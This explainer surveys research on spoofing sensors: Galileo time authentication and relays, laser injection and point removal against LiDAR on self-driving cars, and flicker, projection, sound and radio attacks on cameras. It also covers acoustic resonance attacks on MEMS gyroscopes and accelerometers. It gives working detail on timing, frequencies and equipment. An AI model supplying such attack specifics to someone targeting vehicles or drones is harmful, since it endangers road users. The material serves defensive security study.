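Galileo's Signal Authentication Service isn't ready yet. Engineers began internal tests on 3 December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gives a target of encrypting the signal on all but three older satellites within 2026. In September 2026, Galan-Figueras and colleagues still had only two satellites to use, on opposite sides of the same orbit, so at most one was ever above the horizon. One satellite isn't enough to compute a position, but it is enough to compute the time if the receiver's position is already known. After the usual corrections, the only unknown in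 the pseudorange equation is then the clock error, *δ = (R − d)/c*, where *R* is the pseudorange, *d* is the distance to the satellite and *c* is the speed of light. Using an antenna at a surveyed site near Leuven in Belgium, they were the first to compute the time from an authenticated civilian ranging signal.

Encrypted codes would stop the attack of Motallebighomi and colleagues in its present form, because the attacker could no longer use the codes to tell the satellites' signals apart. An attacker could still separate the signals by pointing a highly directional antenna at each satellite, and then delay each one separately. Tippenhauer and colleagues consider this more laborious method in their analysis of military GPS, whose codes are also secret. The simple relay doesn't need to separate the signals. It would pass on the encrypted codes along with everything else, and the Leuven receiver's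 clock would be wrong by exactly the relay's delay. Galan-Figueras and colleagues exclude such attacks from their work, noting that a receiver can look for unusual signal strength and for traces of the real signal underneath the false one.

If a relay starts while a receiver is already running, the receiver's reported position jumps to the relay's antenna and its clock jumps by the length of the delay. These jumps are another sign of a relay, but a receiver switched on after the relay started has no earlier reading to compare.

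## False and missing objects in LiDAR

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is the laser rangefinder that nearly all robotaxis use to detect nearby vehicles and people. It measures distance by timing its own signal, so unlike a satellite navigation receiver, it doesn't depend on a distant transmitter. But it treats the light it receives as its own, so an attacker can use a laser to send it false signals.

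### Distance from the return time of a pulse

The sensor fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and measures the time until a reflection arrives. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

*d = ct/2*

where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the measured time. If the reflection arrives after 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the light has covered 30 metres and the object is 15 metres away. An error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres.

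The sensor repeats this in thousands of directions and typically completes ten to twenty scans a second. Each measurement becomes a point with three coordinates and a brightness, and together the points form a *point cloud*, a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings.

### How an outside pulse becomes a false point

When a LiDAR points at a wall 60 metres away, the true reflection arrives after 400 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor reports a point at 15 metres. The receiver cannot distinguish the two pulses because both are brief flashes of the right colour. The attacker can therefore set the false point's distance by timing the pulse. The false point always lies in the direction the LiDAR was pointing, but receivers also respond to strong light from well off to one side, so a single laser can falsify points across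 a wide angle.

An attacker who only returns the LiDAR's own pulses can't make an object appear nearer than the attacker. If the attacker is 30 metres away, the pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to arrive and the reply takes another 100, so the LiDAR measures 30 metres. Any delay in replying makes the point appear farther away. To place a point at 15 metres, the attacker must fire at the same instant as the LiDAR, before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, and so must predict when the LiDAR will fire.

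In the earliest experiments, described in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Petit and colleagues created false points in 2015 by relaying a LiDAR's pulses. In 2017, Shin and colleagues synchronized their laser with the sensor, which let them place points at chosen distances, even very close to the victim. Older LiDARs fire in a fixed pattern. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated attacks for testing detection software, assumes that an attacker needs only this publicly available pattern and no access to the car's software.

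Lasers aren't the only way in. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes signal injection with electromagnetic interference, which disturbs the sensor's receiving circuit and other internal parts.

### How real points disappear

A strong false return can also erase a real one. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) exploited two ordinary rules for processing LiDAR data. Common spinning LiDARs report only the strongest return from each pulse by default. The sensor or the driving software then deletes any point closer than a set minimum, often a few tens of centimetres, because very short-range measurements are unreliable.

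A LiDAR pulse reflected by a pedestrian 12 metres away returns after 80 nanoseconds. If the attacker's stronger pulse arrives after 2 nanoseconds, the LiDAR discards the pedestrian's reflection and reports a point at 30 centimetres. The minimum-distance filter then deletes that point, leaving no point in that direction.

This method depends on precise timing. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruder method, high-frequency removal, that does not. The attacker fires pulses so rapidly that at least one falls within every measurement, regardless of when the LiDAR fires. Each real point then jumps to a random distance along its beam, and the outline of a person becomes scattered dots. This amounts to jamming, but the sensor still outputs a full stream of data, which it could sign as usual.

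### From false points to a false or missed object

A self-driving car passes the point cloud to a *detector*, usually a neural network trained on recordings in which people have labeled the cars and pedestrians. The detector draws a box around each group of points it classifies as an object. A tracker follows the boxes from one scan to the next, and the planning software decides whether to brake.

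A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, while Shin and colleagues could inject only about ten in 2017. Researchers at first compensated for the shortage by exploiting the detection software. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reproduced the 2017 attack with better equipment and shaped the false points so that about 60 were enough for the software to detect a car. A year later, another team used about 200 points to imitate cars that were far away or half hidden, which produce few points even when real.

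The 2022 removal attack kept an obstacle's points from reaching the detector, so it did not need to deceive the detector. With a car moving at 5 km/h, Cao and colleagues removed 90% of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7%. The attack also reduced detection rates by 43% to 76% in three systems that combine LiDAR with a camera. The researchers produced collisions with a pedestrian and a stopped vehicle only in a driving simulator, using an idealized version of the attack.

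### Tests on older and newer sensors

Almost all of this work used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues examined nine LiDAR models, including newer ones with features that keep neighbouring sensors from interfering. With *randomized timing*, the sensor varies the interval between its pulses. With *coded pulses*, or pulse fingerprinting, it marks each pulse with a pattern and accepts only reflections that match.

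With better optics and electronics, researchers injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 from up to ten metres away, enough to draw a complete car, a person or letters. An attacker therefore no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. The results below come from stationary sensors.

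| Sensor | Built-in protection | False points injected | Real points removed by rapid pulses | Share of points removed in the affected area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | randomized timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Robosense Helios | randomized timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| Intel L515 | randomized timing | 321 | about 206,000 | 91% |
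| Ouster OS1-32 | randomized timing | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | coded pulses | 113 | 113 | 2% |

The VLP-16 was the only LiDAR on which the researchers could arrange false points into a chosen shape. The VLP-32c has neither protection, but it fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The low figures for the OS1-32 are weak evidence about its defences, because it uses an unusual wavelength and the researchers had no laser to match.

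### What randomized timing prevents

The Livox Horizon fires its pulses 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds apart. An attacker who times a false pulse for the middle of that range can be off by up to 150 nanoseconds, which moves the false point by up to 22.5 metres. The Horizon accepted more false points than any other sensor in the table, but the attacker couldn't choose where they appeared.

Sato and colleagues ran simulations to test whether such scattered points would still be detected as a car. They displaced a vehicle's points according to each sensor's timing and ran several detectors on the result. With the timing of the Helios, the attack's success rate against PointPillars, a widely used detector, fell from 100% to 2%. But the outcome depended heavily on the training data. A version of PointPillars trained on the nuScenes data set detected a car every time, whatever the randomization.

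The simulations may overstate how well the defence works. The spread of 5 nanoseconds that the team measured on the Helios should displace points by about 0.75 metres (*d = ct/2*), but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The paper also recommends as much randomization as possible, yet the attack on the standard version of PointPillars succeeded more often with the largest amount, at a rate of 60%. One reason could be that the scoring counted an attack as successful if any detected object overlapped the intended car at all.

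Randomized timing is much less useful against removal by rapid pulses, because that attack doesn't depend on predicting the timing. One driving simulation included the weaknesses measured in the Helios. A car running Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, approached a parked sedan at 40 km/h. It hit the sedan in all ten trials when the attack began 17 metres away or farther.

### What coded pulses prevent

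The XT32 fires its pulses in pairs and varies the gap between them. It accepts a reflection only if the gap matches the one it sent. A rapid train of false pulses will sometimes contain the right gap by chance. If the sensor tolerates an error of *T* and the attacker's pulses are *S* apart, the chance of a match is roughly *T/S*, and a match is certain once *S* is smaller than *T*. If *S* is ten times *T*, the sensor accepts false pulses in about one measurement in ten.

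The stationary XT32 accepted only about 2% of the spoofed points. An attacker could therefore place roughly a hundred points in a chosen shape, compared with thousands on the VLP-16. Coding reduced the simulated success rate for false objects by only 3% on average, because detectors have learned to recognize cars from very few points. It helped a great deal against missing objects, since most of the real points survived. In the same driving simulation, the car with the XT32 never hit the sedan.

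The detectors that recognized a car from as few as ten points were the hardest to blind and the easiest to fool with a false car. Adjusting a detector's sensitivity can't fix both problems, so better coding in the sensor is the more promising remedy.

Longer codes are difficult because eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. A sensor that sends *N* pulses per measurement can give each only 1/*N* of the power, which shrinks its range by a factor of about √*N*, or about half for four pulses.

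### Attacks on a moving car

These tests did not show whether anyone could hit a small sensor on a fast car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside system that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and tracks it automatically. They presented the work in February 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The off-the-shelf parts cost about $2,300, and they also used about $11,000 of general laboratory equipment.

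They also improved the removal attack. A laser that fires fast enough to defeat coded pulses overheats and becomes too weak to mask the real reflections, so the team fired it only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In stationary indoor tests, this removed 96% of the points in the target area from the XT32 and all of them from the Hesai AT128, another sensor with coded pulses. The earlier attack removed at most 20%. Outdoors, the XT32's detector missed a real car 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

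For the driving tests, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. Detectors processed the LiDAR data but did not control the car. The figures below are for 60 km/h and include the detector's failures without an attack for comparison.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: attack succeeded | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack succeeded | AT128: missed without attack |
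|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

With the Horizon, which has randomized timing, the detector almost never picked up the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Speed made little difference to detection.

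For the AT128, the evidence is good only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at short range to their equipment sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light, but the detector's poor performance makes the attack's effect hard to judge.

They also injected a false wall into the older VLP-32c's scans while the car was travelling at 60 km/h. The wall averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from its apparent position. This attack needs to succeed for only a few scans to cause hard braking.

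They also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without interference, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it ran into the mock car at 5 km/h. In another test, it was travelling at 15 km/h when a false wall appeared, and it stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack continued. The collision is the most direct evidence that false LiDAR data can cause a crash, but the vehicle carried a VLP-32c, which has neither randomized timing nor coded pulses. The team did not test a self-driving vehicle with a newer sensor or at high speed. Commercial robotaxis may also have other protections. The researchers warned several companies before publishing.

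### Recovering the real reflections

During a removal attack, the pedestrian's reflection still reaches the receiver, but the sensor keeps only the strongest peak in the signal and discards the reflection with the rest. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full signal instead. Many newer LiDARs measure in several directions at once. The attacker's laser beam is wider than the sensor, so it produces the same pattern of pulses in every receiver, while real reflections arrive at different times from different objects. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize the shared pattern and remove it.

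The researchers trained the network entirely on simulated data and tested it on a real sensor under a real attack. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% while driving at up to 30.5 km/h. It needs a specially built sensor because ordinary LiDARs don't output the full signal.

The chip in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the code by varying the relative brightness of the two pulses as well as the gap between them. If the sensor sends the pulses at a brightness ratio of 5 to 3, a dark coat weakens both equally, so their echoes keep that ratio, whereas a train of identical false pulses has a ratio of 1 to 1. With a pedestrian 40 metres away and an attack in progress, the chip preserved 73% of the measurements with this method and none without it.

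The test was indoors, and the chip did not yet check the pulses as they arrived. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They add that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require other defences, because a relayed pair has the right gap and could keep the right ratio.

### False positions and mirrors

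Many vehicles also use LiDAR to work out where they are, by matching each new point cloud to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, injected a false wall that moves back and forth, which gradually shifts the computed position away from the true one. Earlier attacks of this kind worked mainly in places with few features, but this one also succeeded among buildings and indoors, in simulations and in real tests. The researchers cite an estimate that a 29-centimetre error can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. As a defence, they check the position computed from LiDAR against the vehicle's motion sensors.

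An attacker can also cause such errors with a mirror instead of a laser. If the mirror stands 10 metres from the LiDAR and reflects its pulse onto a wall 8 metres from the mirror, the light returns by the same route after 120 nanoseconds. The sensor reports a point 18 metres away, straight behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), a swivelling mirror caused position errors of up to 6.03 metres with the AT128. Coded pulses and randomized timing don't help, because the reflected light is the sensor's own. *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses software to find and delete the phantom points after the sensor measures them.

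## Light, sound and radio interference with cameras

An ordinary camera sends out no signal, so it can't check the light entering its lens the way a LiDAR can check an echo against the pulse it sent. Attackers have falsified camera pictures with projected images, flickering light, sound and radio waves.

### How a camera turns light into numbers

An image sensor is a grid of pixels, each with a photodiode that turns incoming light into electric charge. The charge builds up during the exposure, so a brighter scene or a longer exposure produces more. The camera measures each pixel's charge, converts the result to a number and passes the numbers to a processor, which makes the finished picture. A photodiode can't distinguish colors, so every pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter. Rows of red and green filters alternate with rows of green and blue ones, and the processor estimates each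 pixel's two missing colors from its neighbors.

There are two main types of sensor. A CCD (charge-coupled device) moves the charges from pixel to pixel towards a single output, which measures them one after another. It can hold a whole image's charges while they wait, so all its pixels can be exposed at the same moment. Engineers call this a *global shutter*. A CMOS sensor (the name refers to the manufacturing process) measures the charge inside each pixel. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, explain that giving it enough memory for a global shutter would remove its main advantage, which is that it is cheap. Most CMOS sensors therefore use a *rolling shutter*, which exposes and reads one row after another. If a camera takes *F* pictures a second and has *N* rows, it moves to the next row every

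*t_row = 1/(F·N)*

seconds. With 25 pictures a second and 1,000 rows, that is 40 microseconds. The top and bottom of one picture therefore show slightly different moments, which is why fast-moving objects look slanted.

### Projected images

The simplest way to falsify a picture is to change what is in front of the camera. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a test in which a projector casts false lane lines onto a track. The lines look real both to people and on camera, and the driving software reacts to them as it was designed to react to lane lines.

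The main evidence from production cars is older. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) from Tesla and Mobileye, using two generations of Model X hardware and the Mobileye 630. When they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla stopped suddenly in the middle of the road and the Mobileye gave false notifications. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), an image that lasted 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record the image about 13 times in the first case and four times in the second. Tesla has since introduced newer hardware, so the test doesn't show how its current cars would react.

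A driver could see the false sign too, but only by looking at the right part of the billboard at the right moment. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a version that doesn't depend on timing, in which the attacker hides the sign in the design of a printed advertisement. Driver-assistance software can detect the hidden sign, but drivers and printing staff are not meant to notice it.

Every stage of the measurement chain works correctly in these attacks. They succeed because a single picture doesn't record depth, so a flat image of a pedestrian can look like a real one. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies optical illusions to face recognition, adds that higher-resolution sensors are more susceptible to detailed fakes unless they have other defenses. A LiDAR pointed at a projected pedestrian would detect only the road surface, but it would help less with a sign on a billboard, because real road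 signs are also flat.

### Flickering light

With a rolling shutter, a short flash brightens only the rows that are collecting light at that moment. The number of rows is roughly

*(exposure time + length of the flash) / t_row*

In the camera with 40 microseconds between rows, a 200-microsecond exposure and an equally long flash would produce a stripe about ten rows high. If the flash repeats exactly once per picture, the stripe stays in the same place.

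Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues aimed a flickering laser at seven CMOS cameras, including a webcam, several home-security cameras and an iPhone 7, and stripes appeared in the images from all seven. An eighth camera, a CCD with a global shutter, showed no stripes because a flash affects every row of its image at once.

To measure the effect on object detection, the researchers recorded stripes from a real surveillance camera and laid them over existing footage of traffic and public places, producing about seven million altered images. In the worst case, the faster of two detectors missed 90% of the objects it had found in the original footage, and the slower one missed 65%. This was a partial simulation, and the stripes were placed at random because an outsider can't see the camera's output. The stripes were also hard to detect automatically. In one comparison, a test for sudden changes between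 images, set to give no false alarms, caught every case of a blinding light but less than 7% of the striped images.

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a colored stripe to change the apparent color of a traffic light. The stripe has to cover the light but leave it visible enough for the software to detect a traffic light. In stationary tests with five cameras and two recognition systems, the attack turned red into green about 21% of the time and green into red about 45%.

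The researchers then put a camera behind a car's windshield and drove at up to about 20 km/h, while a colleague at the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away, aimed the laser by hand with a telescope. The laser stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 trials. The software mistook red for green in 16 of 38 attempts and green for red in 9 of 50, an overall success rate of 28%. Green-to-red attacks had been easier in the stationary tests, so the success rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up. The software wasn't driving the car, so Yan and colleagues replayed their best results in a simulator to see what it would have done. The simulated car sometimes ran a red light.

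A pedestrian at the crossing would see the traffic light stay red. The car's occupants might well notice the laser, because its spot was about 15 centimetres wide at 40 metres, and the researchers warn that it could injure passengers' eyes. Indoors, an attacker who controls the lighting can avoid being noticed. *Invisible Perturbations* (2021) uses flicker that people can't see, but it can add only translucent stripes in a few colors to the image, and long exposures weaken them. The building's operator controls the lamps, which an outsider rarely would.

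### Sound

Many cameras have an image stabilizer to prevent blur when they shake. Small motion sensors measure the shaking, and the stabilizer shifts the lens or the image sensor the opposite way, or software corrects the picture afterwards. Sound at the right pitch can make a motion sensor report movement that isn't happening. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this to make a stationary camera's stabilizer compensate for imaginary movement, which blurred the picture even though the image sensor was working properly.

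Ji and colleagues calculate how much blur a false motion reading causes. If the sensor reports a sideways acceleration *a* during an exposure of length *T*, the image of an object at distance *u* moves by

*L = f·a·T²/(2u)*

where *f* is the focal length of the lens. If it reports that the camera is rolling at an angular speed *ω*, the whole image turns by an angle *ωT*, whatever the distance. Suppose that the lens has a focal length of 5 millimetres, the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second and the object is 10 metres away. A false acceleration as strong as gravity then moves the image by about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is less than the width of a typical pixel. A false roll of half a radian (29 degrees) per second smears a point 500 pixels from the center over five pixels. For distant objects, then, false rotation should matter much more. Both effects grow with exposure time,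 so cameras should be more vulnerable in the dark.

Ji and colleagues first tested the idea by blurring road pictures in Photoshop. A detector that had identified a car with 99.7% confidence no longer found it after moderate blurring. In other pictures, it classified a car as a bus and detected a person where there was none. The team then tested the attack on four research detectors and the one in Baidu's Apollo software. A later paper, *Giving AI a Headache* (Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues, 2026), puts the attack's success rate at nearly 100%.

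Bystanders can't hear the ultrasound that such attacks use, but it fades quickly in air. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues therefore tried low, audible tones, which travel farther and bend around obstacles. They played the tones while a webcam filmed 100 pictures on a monitor, and at the most effective pitches the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. The webcam had no stabilizer, so its images probably blurred because of real vibration, perhaps of its light autofocus lens. However, they had fixed the webcam rigidly to the loudspeaker, so the experiment doesn't show that low sound from across a street could shake a camera enough to harm detection.

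### Radio interference

Radio waves can disturb the image signal after the photodiodes have converted light into charge, because the camera's wiring acts as an antenna. In a CCD camera, the pixels' signals travel one after another along the same analog path to the analog-to-digital converter. Interference that arrives while one pixel's signal is on that path makes only that pixel brighter or darker. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, altered images at the level of single pixels and showed that the changes could disrupt a barcode scanner.

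Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GhostShot*, extended the method to whole pictures in color and in normal light. They varied the strength of the interference from pixel to pixel, so the changes in brightness formed an image. They could add color because neighboring pixels have different color filters. For example, brightening only the pixels behind red filters adds red to the picture.

The attack worked on all 15 commercial CCD cameras tested, each in its original case. In the main tests, a camera filmed a monitor with the antenna seven centimetres away. The attack added flames to pictures without a fire and used stripes to hide real flames. Two fire detectors, each tested on two sets of pictures, were right 77% to 83% of the time without the attack and 15% to 21% of the time under it, which is much worse than guessing. More than ten code-reading systems also decoded QR codes that existed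 only in the interference. Some of the false images, such as a printed notice that appeared on a sheet of paper, could also mislead people.

Distance is the main obstacle for an attacker. Ren and colleagues measured the effect up to 60 centimetres away and found that it weakened steadily with distance. They calculate that the necessary power grows with the square of the distance, so moving from seven centimetres to seven metres would require 10,000 times as much.

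CMOS cameras are vulnerable at a later point, the connection that carries the digitized rows from the sensor to the processor. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) interfered with this connection in *GlitchHiker*. Its error check correctly detects damaged rows, but on the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that they studied closely, the receiver discards a damaged row and writes the next one in its place. Every row below then moves up by one, so the processor mistakes red-green rows for green-blue ones and produces the wrong colors over much of the picture, until the loss of another row restores the order.

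The attack worked on eight camera systems, from up to 30 centimetres away with a directional antenna. A single discolored band changed the output of four object detectors in 83% to 98.5% of attempts. This measure is generous because one missed, mislabeled or falsely detected object was enough for an attempt to count as successful. The researchers also attached a small device to the back of a dashboard camera in a car, and the camera's pictures caused the same kinds of errors in a detector.

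In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that interference can also enter a CMOS sensor's analog circuits before the signal is digitized, so conventional integrity checks don't detect it.

Nobody at the scene can see or hear radio interference, though they might notice a device a few centimetres from the camera. Anyone who looked at the pictures would notice the colored bands.

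### A staged scene or a false record

Projecting a road sign is like putting a cold pack on a thermometer. The attacker stages the scene, and the camera accurately records it. Flickering light, sound and radio waves instead falsify the image of a real scene, adding stripes, blur or flames that nobody there could have seen.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude visible light aimed at a camera from their survey because cameras are built to record it. This criterion puts the striped traffic light in the same class as the projected sign. It is more useful for a verifier to know whether a person standing beside the camera would have seen what the picture shows.

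If a camera signs its finished pictures, the signature is valid in all these cases. Signing earlier would help only against Jiang and colleagues' attack. If the sensor chip signed each image before sending it to the processor, the lost rows would be detectable because the image that arrived would no longer match its hash. The chip would still sign images containing stripes, blur or interference from the analog circuits.

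A global shutter prevents the stripes, but a bright enough light can still blind the camera. Shielding weakens radio interference, but neither defense helps against a staged scene.

Staging the scene is usually the easier method for an operator. If an inspector relies on a signed picture of an unbroken seal on a storeroom door, the operator can break the seal and put a photograph of the intact door in front of the lens. Ren and colleagues dismiss holding up a fake image because it would expose the attacker at once, but that assumes somebody else is there to see it. The photograph has to stay in place while the camera is running, however, and an inspector who arrived without warning would find it.

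## Sound that produces false motion readings

The small motion sensors that steady a camera's picture are also in phones, drones, scooters and fitness trackers. An *accelerometer* measures changes in speed and the pull of gravity, and a *gyroscope* measures how fast a device is turning. Both contain tiny moving parts, and an attacker can inject a false signal by playing sound at the right pitch to shake those parts while the device stays still.

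### Microscopic masses on springs

Most of these sensors are *micro-electro-mechanical systems* (MEMS), which means that their moving parts are small enough to fit inside a chip. A MEMS accelerometer contains a mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch or compress. The sensor measures how far the mass has moved and works out the acceleration from that. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), give the formula as

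*a = −kd/m*

where *d* is the displacement, *k* is the stiffness of the springs and *m* is the mass.

In a gyroscope, the electronics keep a mass vibrating in one direction. When the device turns, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways, and the push grows with the speed of the turn. The gyroscope measures the sideways displacement and reports it as rotation. Neither sensor can distinguish displacement caused by motion from displacement caused by sound.

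### Resonance

Sound is a wave of pressure, so it pushes on the mass too. The equation for a mass on a spring under a regular push is

*mx″ + cx′ + kx = F cos(2πft)*

where *x* is the displacement, *c* is the damping, *F* is the strength of the push and *f* is its frequency. After a single knock, the mass swings at its natural frequency, *f₀ = √(k/m)/2π*. Under a regular push it settles into a vibration of size

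*X = (F/k) / √((1 − r²)² + (r/Q)²)*, with *r = f/f₀*

*Q* is large when the damping is weak. A steady push of force *F* moves the mass by *F/k*. A tone of the same strength at twice the natural frequency moves it only about a third as far. At the natural frequency (*r = 1*), the first term under the root vanishes and the tone moves the mass *Q* times as far as the steady push, or a hundred times as far if *Q* is 100.

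A tiny movement of the mass inside an accelerometer can imitate a real acceleration. If the accelerometer's natural frequency is 5,000 Hz, gravity displaces the mass by only about ten nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) write in *Injected and Delivered* that accelerometers usually resonate at audible frequencies, while gyroscopes often resonate at ultrasonic ones.

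### How a fast vibration becomes a slow movement

Aliasing in the analog-to-digital converter can make a vibration of thousands of cycles a second look like a tilt or a turn, even though the vibration averages to zero.

If a sensor takes 200 samples a second and sound shakes its mass at 2,003 Hz, the mass completes 10.015 cycles between samples. The ten whole cycles don't appear in the data, so each sample seems to come 0.015 of a cycle after the last one. Over 200 samples, that adds up to three cycles, so the data show a slow rocking at 3 Hz. At exactly 2,000 Hz, every sample measures the mass at the same point in its swing, and the data show a constant offset whose size depends on that point.

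| Vibration of the mass | Cycles between samples | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 Hz | 10 | a constant offset |
| 2,003 Hz | 10.015 | a 3 Hz wave |
| 1,997 Hz | 9.985 | a 3 Hz wave running backwards |
| 2,090 Hz | 10.45 | a 90 Hz wave |

In symbols, write the vibration's frequency as *F = nF_s + ε*, where *F_s* is the sampling rate and *n* is a whole number. Sample number *i* is then

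*A sin(2πFi/F_s + φ) = A sin(2πεi/F_s + φ)*

because the *n·i* whole cycles drop out. The left side is the fast vibration and the right side is a slow one, and they give identical numbers at every sample. No filter after the converter can separate the false 3 Hz rocking from a real one. Such a filter could remove the 90 Hz wave in the last row, but it would remove any real 90 Hz movement as well. The filter has to come before the converter, where the disturbance is still a voltage changing 2,003 times a second.

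Even a filter placed before the converter may not be enough. An overloaded amplifier can cut off one side of the vibration more than the other, so the average is no longer zero, and the filter passes this constant offset on to the converter. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a gyroscope's electronics also turn a disturbing tone into a signal at the difference between the tone's frequency and that of the mass's own driven vibration. A tone 3 Hz away from the driven vibration therefore becomes a 3 Hz signal before sampling.

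### Gyroscopes and falling drones

Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), played pure tones to 15 models of gyroscope from a speaker ten centimetres away. Seven resonated, and their readings fluctuated up to 31 times as much as in silence. Some of the other eight may also be vulnerable. The data sheets for five of them list resonant frequencies that the test failed to find, and the researchers suspect their pitch steps were too coarse.

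They then built two drones with gyroscopes from the vulnerable group and mounted a small speaker on each, again ten centimetres from the sensor. One drone fell in all 20 trials because its flight software treated the erratic readings as real and swung the rotors between their lowest and highest speeds. The other kept flying because sound affected its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetic compass to measure rotation around that axis.

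The attack disrupted the drone's flight, but the researchers couldn't choose where the drone went. It also worked only at very short range. They calculated that the same speaker would reach about 17 centimetres and that a powerful commercial loudspeaker could bring the drone down from about 38 metres, but they tested neither distance. The 38-metre estimate also doesn't account for the difficulty of aiming at a drone in flight.

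### Accelerometers that spelled a word

Trippel and colleagues wanted to control the false readings. They tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, again with the speaker ten centimetres away, and 17 responded to sound. Readings from 15 models fluctuated because the filter before the converter let some of the vibration through. Readings from 13 shifted by a constant amount because the sound overloaded the amplifier. Eleven models had both faults.

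The faults allow different degrees of control. With a leaky filter, an attacker can tune the sound to a multiple of the sampling rate, as in the first row of the table, and vary it to shape the output. This control lasted one or two seconds on sensors with a built-in converter, whose timing drifted, and up to 30 seconds on some sensors with a separate, more accurate converter. With an overloaded amplifier, the attacker doesn't have to match the sampling rate, and the control lasts indefinitely. The researchers used both methods to make the acceleration readings of motionless sensors trace the word "WALNUT".

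The researchers also attacked complete products. In one test, a phone controlled a toy car by tilting, and a music file played on the phone disturbed its accelerometer and steered the car. In another, a stationary Fitbit fitness tracker counted about 2,100 steps in 40 minutes, which earned 21 points in a rewards scheme, though the researchers didn't claim the rewards. The tracker's owner gains from false steps, so this is a case of an operator deceiving a verifier. The owner could also produce false steps without sound, by tying the tracker to something that swings.

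### Keeping control as the sampling rate drifts

Holding a false reading steady is hard because every converter's sampling rate drifts slightly. If the rate changes by *Δ*, the frequency of the false signal changes by *−nΔ*, where *n* is the tone's frequency divided by the sampling rate, rounded to the nearest whole number. For a 20,000 Hz tone and 200 samples a second, *n* is 100, so a drift of 0.01 samples a second shifts the false signal by one cycle per second. This turns a constant offset into a slow wave, and the gyroscope's false turns to the left cancel those to the right.

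Tu and colleagues found two ways around this. In the first, the attacker plays the sound loudly while the false reading points in the desired direction and softly while it points the other way. In the second, the attacker switches between two tones on either side of a multiple of the sampling rate, such as the 2,003 and 1,997 Hz tones in the table. Each switch reverses the false wave, so a reading that was about to change direction rises again instead. If the wave has height *A*, the loud-and-soft method gives an average turning speed of at most *A/π*, and switching gives *2A/π*.

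With the first method, an iPhone 5 lying still recorded a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds. With the second, switching, an iPhone 7 recorded 372 degrees in the same time. The iPhone 5's total was larger because its peak reading was about ten times as high. Relative to the peak reading, switching produced nearly four times as large a turn.

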